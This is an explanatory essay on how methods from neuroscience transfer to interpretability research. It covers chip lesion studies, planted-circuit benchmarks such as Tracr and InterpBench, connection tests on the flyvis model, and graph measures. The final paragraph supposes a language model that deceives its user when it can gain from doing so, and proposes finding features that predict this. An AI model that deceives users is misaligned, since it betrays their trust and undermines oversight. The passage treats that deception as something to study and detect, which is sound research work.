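Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as one addition. A better theory would also have helped, because someone who suspects a chip contains adders can look for them. Kim and colleagues had both advantages when they tested the fly's compass.

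The study doesn't show that the methods are useless, because Jonas and Kording used each one in a standard form and largely on its own, whereas a good laboratory would use one result to plan the next experiment. They describe the work as a check on naive use. But most of the misleading results looked like findings that neuroscientists publish about brains, and nothing in the data marked them as misleading.

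Other researchers have since used the chip to develop methods. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022), researchers perturbed single transistors to find out which others each one affects. They then trained a network to infer these influences from recordings of one part of the chip and tested it on another part.

### Is a chip a fair test?

The neuroscientist Petrucco objects in *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* that the same methods have worked much better on brains. Researchers have found neurons that respond to a particular person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston, and can predict an animal's path from its neural activity and selectively erase some of its memories.

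Petrucco's explanation is that engineers deliberately kept the levels of a computer separate. The people who designed the transistors hardly thought about video games, and a programmer can rewrite a game without touching the chip, so there is no reason for one transistor's activity to follow anything in the game. Nobody can redesign one level of a brain without changing the others. Development and learning gradually change how its neurons connect and fire, and the results have to work for the whole animal. Gradient descent likewise adjusts each weight of an artificial network according to its effect on the final output. He thinks these processes make the parts of brains and trained networks track the outside world more closely than transistors do.

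This is a plausible reason why tuning curves reveal more in a trained network than in a chip. The many interpretable features in language models fit it. But a part can track something that the system doesn't use. For example, the transistors' tuning to brightness probably reflected different stages of the game. Because of superposition, the tuning curves of single units may also miss much of what a trained network tracks. Petrucco offers the argument as a guess and asks whether anyone has made it more rigorously. One test would be to train an artificial network to play Space Invaders, then apply the same seven methods to it and to the chip.

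He thinks researchers can find variables inside brains and language models and sometimes use them to steer behaviour, but can't yet explain either as precisely as they can explain how turning a key starts an engine.

### Recording and perturbing everything

Kording and 36 other researchers propose a different remedy in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023). They argue that engineers can simulate a chip because they know how each transistor's output depends on its inputs, and that neuroscientists should measure the same relationship for every neuron. Two neurons may be active together without either affecting the other, so observing them is not enough. Researchers have to stimulate the inputs, alone and in combination, while recording the outputs.

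Haspel and colleagues think this is feasible only in the worm, where researchers can identify each of the 302 neurons and combine data from many animals. They estimate that one automated microscope could process 50,000 worms a year, recording ten paralysed worms side by side. To avoid aiming a laser at single cells, they would engineer worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of responding to light. A flash would activate an average of about two random neurons per worm. About 13% of the worms would have no responsive neurons and could serve as controls.

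By a rough calculation, a given neuron would respond to light in about 50,000 / 150 ≈ 333 worms a year, which is plenty. A given pair would respond together in about 50,000 / 150² ≈ 2 worms a year, and a given group of three in one worm every 70 years or so. More microscopes would help with pairs, but modellers would have to infer the effects of larger combinations. That could be difficult if the worm's neurons do more than add up their inputs.

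Jonas and Kording had complete recordings of their chip and could perturb any transistor, yet the standard methods failed. Complete data alone would therefore not produce an explanation. Haspel and colleagues expect the data to produce a faithful simulation first, on which researchers could test explanations quickly and cheaply. They would count the simulation as successful if a group of, say, 1,000 simulated worms varied and reacted like a group of real ones. Their first target excludes learning, because learning takes longer than the recordings they have in mind.

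### Networks with planted circuits

Interpretability researchers can build networks that contain a known mechanism and check whether their methods find it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that translates short, readable code directly into the weights of a transformer. One example network calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". It marks each letter with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention operation then averages the marks up to each position. For the input "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

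These networks are unrealistic because each variable has its own space and most weights are zero. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by using gradient descent to compress the variables into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network worked just as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14.

However, compression seems to have changed the mechanism of a network that sorts numbers. The original network used a separate dimension for each place a number could take in the sorted list. The compressed network apparently used a single dimension whose value gave the number's place. It still sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. A researcher who used the original code as the answer key would therefore have marked a correct explanation of the compressed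 network as wrong.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to train more realistic networks while keeping the planted mechanism. Suppose the planted program adds two numbers and doubles the result, and one unit should hold the sum. For the inputs 1 and 2, the sum is 3 and the output is 6. If we replace that sum with 9, the sum for 4 and 5, the program outputs 18. Training pushes the network to give 18 too when we replace the unit's value for 1 and 2 with its value for 4 and 5.

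That training is not enough, because other units might also contribute to the answer. So Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the output when they swapped the activations of units outside the circuit. In the example, the output should stay at 6. Without the penalty, units that were supposed to be irrelevant often affected the answer.

They made 86 networks this way and used 16 of them to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did best. Edge attribution patching, a faster method, estimates the effect of each intervention from gradients (how much the output would change after a tiny change in each connection). Its basic version did poorly, but a version that averages gradients over a series of intermediate steps did about as well as ACDC. ACDC was also clearly better than another method, subnetwork probing,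 on these networks with known circuits. An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits that people had found by hand, had not clearly separated the two.

The ranking may not carry over to ordinary networks. Gradients in the planted networks were unusually small, perhaps because of the strict training, which would disadvantage methods that rely on them. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some units outside the circuits affected the output, so the answer key may be partly wrong. Each network also performs only one small task. Lindner and colleagues regard tests like these as a minimum bar, because a method that fails on a planted circuit is unlikely to work on a language model, though passing doesn't guarantee that it will.

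### Testing every connection

Researchers can avoid planting a circuit if a trained network is small enough for them to test every part. In October 2026, Dhawan did this with flyvis, the model of the fly's motion pathways with wiring from a connectome. It has 604 types of connection, each linking one cell type to another. In ten of the 50 published models, he disabled each type of connection in turn and measured

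effect = (M − M′) / M

where M is the strength of the model's motion signal and M′ is its strength after the intervention. If the signal falls from 10 to 7, the effect is 0.3. He then checked how well faster methods could estimate these effects.

There are several ways to disable a connection. One is to set its signal to zero. Another is to replace the signal with its average over other videos, which removes only what is specific to the current video. Two invented connections show how much this choice can matter:

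| | Connection A | Connection B |
|---|---|---|
| Signal on this video | 5 | 1 |
| Average signal on other videos | 4.9 | 0 |
| Change in output per unit of signal | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated effect of setting it to zero | 5 × 2 = 10 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Estimated effect of using the average | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

Connection A delivers a strong, nearly constant signal that the network needs but that contains little information about this video. A is therefore five times as important as B by the first measure and a tenth as important by the second.

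The standard form of edge attribution patching estimates the effect of setting a connection's signal to zero. Dhawan compared these estimates with the true effects of replacing each signal with its average. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated, was 0.126. When he changed the formula to estimate the effect of this replacement, as in the last row of the table, the correlation rose to 0.872.

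Despite the low figure, Dhawan found that the original method's estimates had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true effects of setting connections to zero. Someone who saw only the 0.126 might have rejected a good method because the test did not match what the method estimated. The mismatch had less effect on which connections ranked highest. The top 20 connections by the original estimates included about 10 of the 20 most important, compared with about 13 for the corrected estimates.

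Even knowing the true effect of every individual connection did not reveal a circuit. Dhawan ranked the connections by their true effects, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to zero. He typically had to keep 320 of the 604 to reproduce the full model's response to at least six of eight test clips. A search that built up a circuit one connection at a time found no set of 60 or fewer that worked.

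Another version of the search replaced each disabled signal with its average on the same clip. It seemed to do far better, finding a working circuit in 16 of 20 cases, typically with four or five connections, but 13 of those 16 circuits had no path from the light-sensing cells to the output. The inserted averages differed from clip to clip, so they carried information about what the clip showed. This is a useful warning for interpretability researchers, who often replace activations with averages, and it is why Dhawan took his main averages from other videos.

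### Different circuits in different models

Dhawan also searched all 50 models for circuits made of whole cell types. The models had already differed in how much they depended on T4 and T5, the fly's main motion detectors, and this time he looked for cell types that keep those detectors tuned to direction. He started with a core of 21 types, including T4, T5 and the light-sensing cells, and added others one at a time. In 25 models, adding between 3 and 15 types produced a set that preserved the tuning of at least six of the eight kinds of T4 and T5 cell. The search found no such set in the other 25 models.

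The cell type Mi1, which belongs to the known motion pathway, appeared in all 25 successful sets. TmY15 appeared in 23, although it isn't part of that pathway. The rest of the circuit varied from model to model. TmY15 might be worth testing in living flies, but all the models share the same wiring and training task, so they could also share the same error.

The textbook motion pathway preserved the tuning in only 4 of the 50 models. Dhawan had predicted it would work in at least seven of the ten models with the lowest recorded error, but it worked in only one. Still, the pathway did better than all 20 random sets of the same size in 35 models.

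These circuits explain the models better than they explain the fly. Dhawan compared each set with the full model's tuning, which was often wrong. Only 190 of the 400 preferred directions across the 50 models were within 45 degrees of the direction measured in flies; guessing would give about 100. The test also ignored how strongly the cells responded. When he retested six of the successful sets and required responses of roughly normal strength, only two passed.

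A circuit found in one flyvis model may therefore be absent from another. The same could be true of large language models, but there is usually no second training run to check.

### Graph measures and their controls

*A Path Already Walked*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes that interpretability researchers borrow from network neuroscience, which studies brains as graphs. The field's measures describe how a whole network is organised, such as whether it divides into communities or has highly connected hubs.

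A transformer can be represented by many different graphs. The nodes could be units, attention heads (separate attention operations within a layer) or features. A link could represent a weight, a correlation between two nodes' activations, or the effect of changing one node on the other. Under the proposal, researchers would state these choices, the set of prompts, the null network they will use for comparison, and the behaviour they expect the graph to predict.

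The null matters because hubs tend to connect to one another just by having many links. A standard measure of whether they do so more than expected, called a rich club, is

Φ_norm = Φ / Φ_random

where Φ is the share of possible links between hubs that actually exist, and Φ_random is the same share in rewired networks whose nodes keep their numbers of links. Suppose ten hubs have 30 of the 45 possible links between them, so Φ is 0.67. This looks like a tight core. If the rewired networks average 27 links, Φ_random is 0.60 and the ratio is only 1.11, so most of the apparent core follows from the number of links each hub has.

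For a transformer, the rewiring must also preserve the order of the layers. Signals in a single pass run from earlier layers to later ones, so ignoring that order would mean comparing the model with a network that could not exist.

The proposal lists eight claims to test and the results that would count against each. The claim about rich clubs fails if the rich-club ratio is 1 or less, or if the overlap between the hubs and the parts that interventions show to be important is no greater than expected by chance. In a suggested first experiment, researchers would treat attention heads as nodes and the measured effects of interventions as links. The graph measure would have to predict the results of further interventions better than counting components does.

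The paper reports no experiments on transformers, so nobody yet knows whether any of the eight claims is true. Some of the measures may also transfer badly. If every node links to every later one, the shortest path between them is always a single step, so measures based on path length are uninformative. In the worm, the hubs in the wiring were mostly different from the hubs in the measured signals, so a graph of a transformer's weights could be just as misleading about influence. The controls and failure criteria look more useful than the measures, and interpretability researchers could apply these controls and criteria now to published circuits.

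### Reducing a model to a few features

Neuroscientists who model single neurons have another technique that may transfer. They start with a detailed simulation and look for the smallest set of features that predicts its output in one situation. One group did this for neurons in the rat's cortex during a passive touch to a whisker under anaesthesia. The simulation had thousands of parameters describing the shape of the dendrites and their ion channels. The reduced model fits on one line:

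P(spike) = f(Σ a(distance) × b(time) − c)

For each recently active synapse, the model multiplies a weight for its distance from the cell body by a weight for how long ago it was active. Excitatory and inhibitory synapses have separate weights. The model adds up the results, subtracts a penalty c if the neuron has just fired, and uses a fixed function f to turn the total into the probability that the neuron fires. It predicted the simulated neuron's spikes with 97% accuracy. The researchers repeated the procedure with seven neuron models that differed in shape and ion channels, and got qualitatively the same formula each time.

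Beniaguev and colleagues had needed a network with up to eight layers to imitate a similar cell. The two results are compatible, because the larger network covered a much wider range of inputs. Restricting the situation made the formula less general but simple enough for a person to read. The formula would need more features to cover a rat that is actively moving its whiskers.

The 97% accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline, because a model that never predicts a spike would score 97% on a neuron that is silent in 97% of time steps. The agreement between the seven neurons suggests that the formula captures more than that. Both the detailed neurons and the test data were simulated, so the result doesn't show how well the formula predicts a living cell.

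AI developers could try the same approach on a narrow but important situation, such as one where a language model could gain something by deceiving its user. They would look for a formula that predicts from a few features whether the model deceives. A feature can predict an output without causing it, just as the activity of certain transistors was correlated with brightness, so the developers would have to change those features inside the model and check whether its answers change as the formula predicts. Even if the formula passed this test, they would only know that it works in situations like the ones they sampled.
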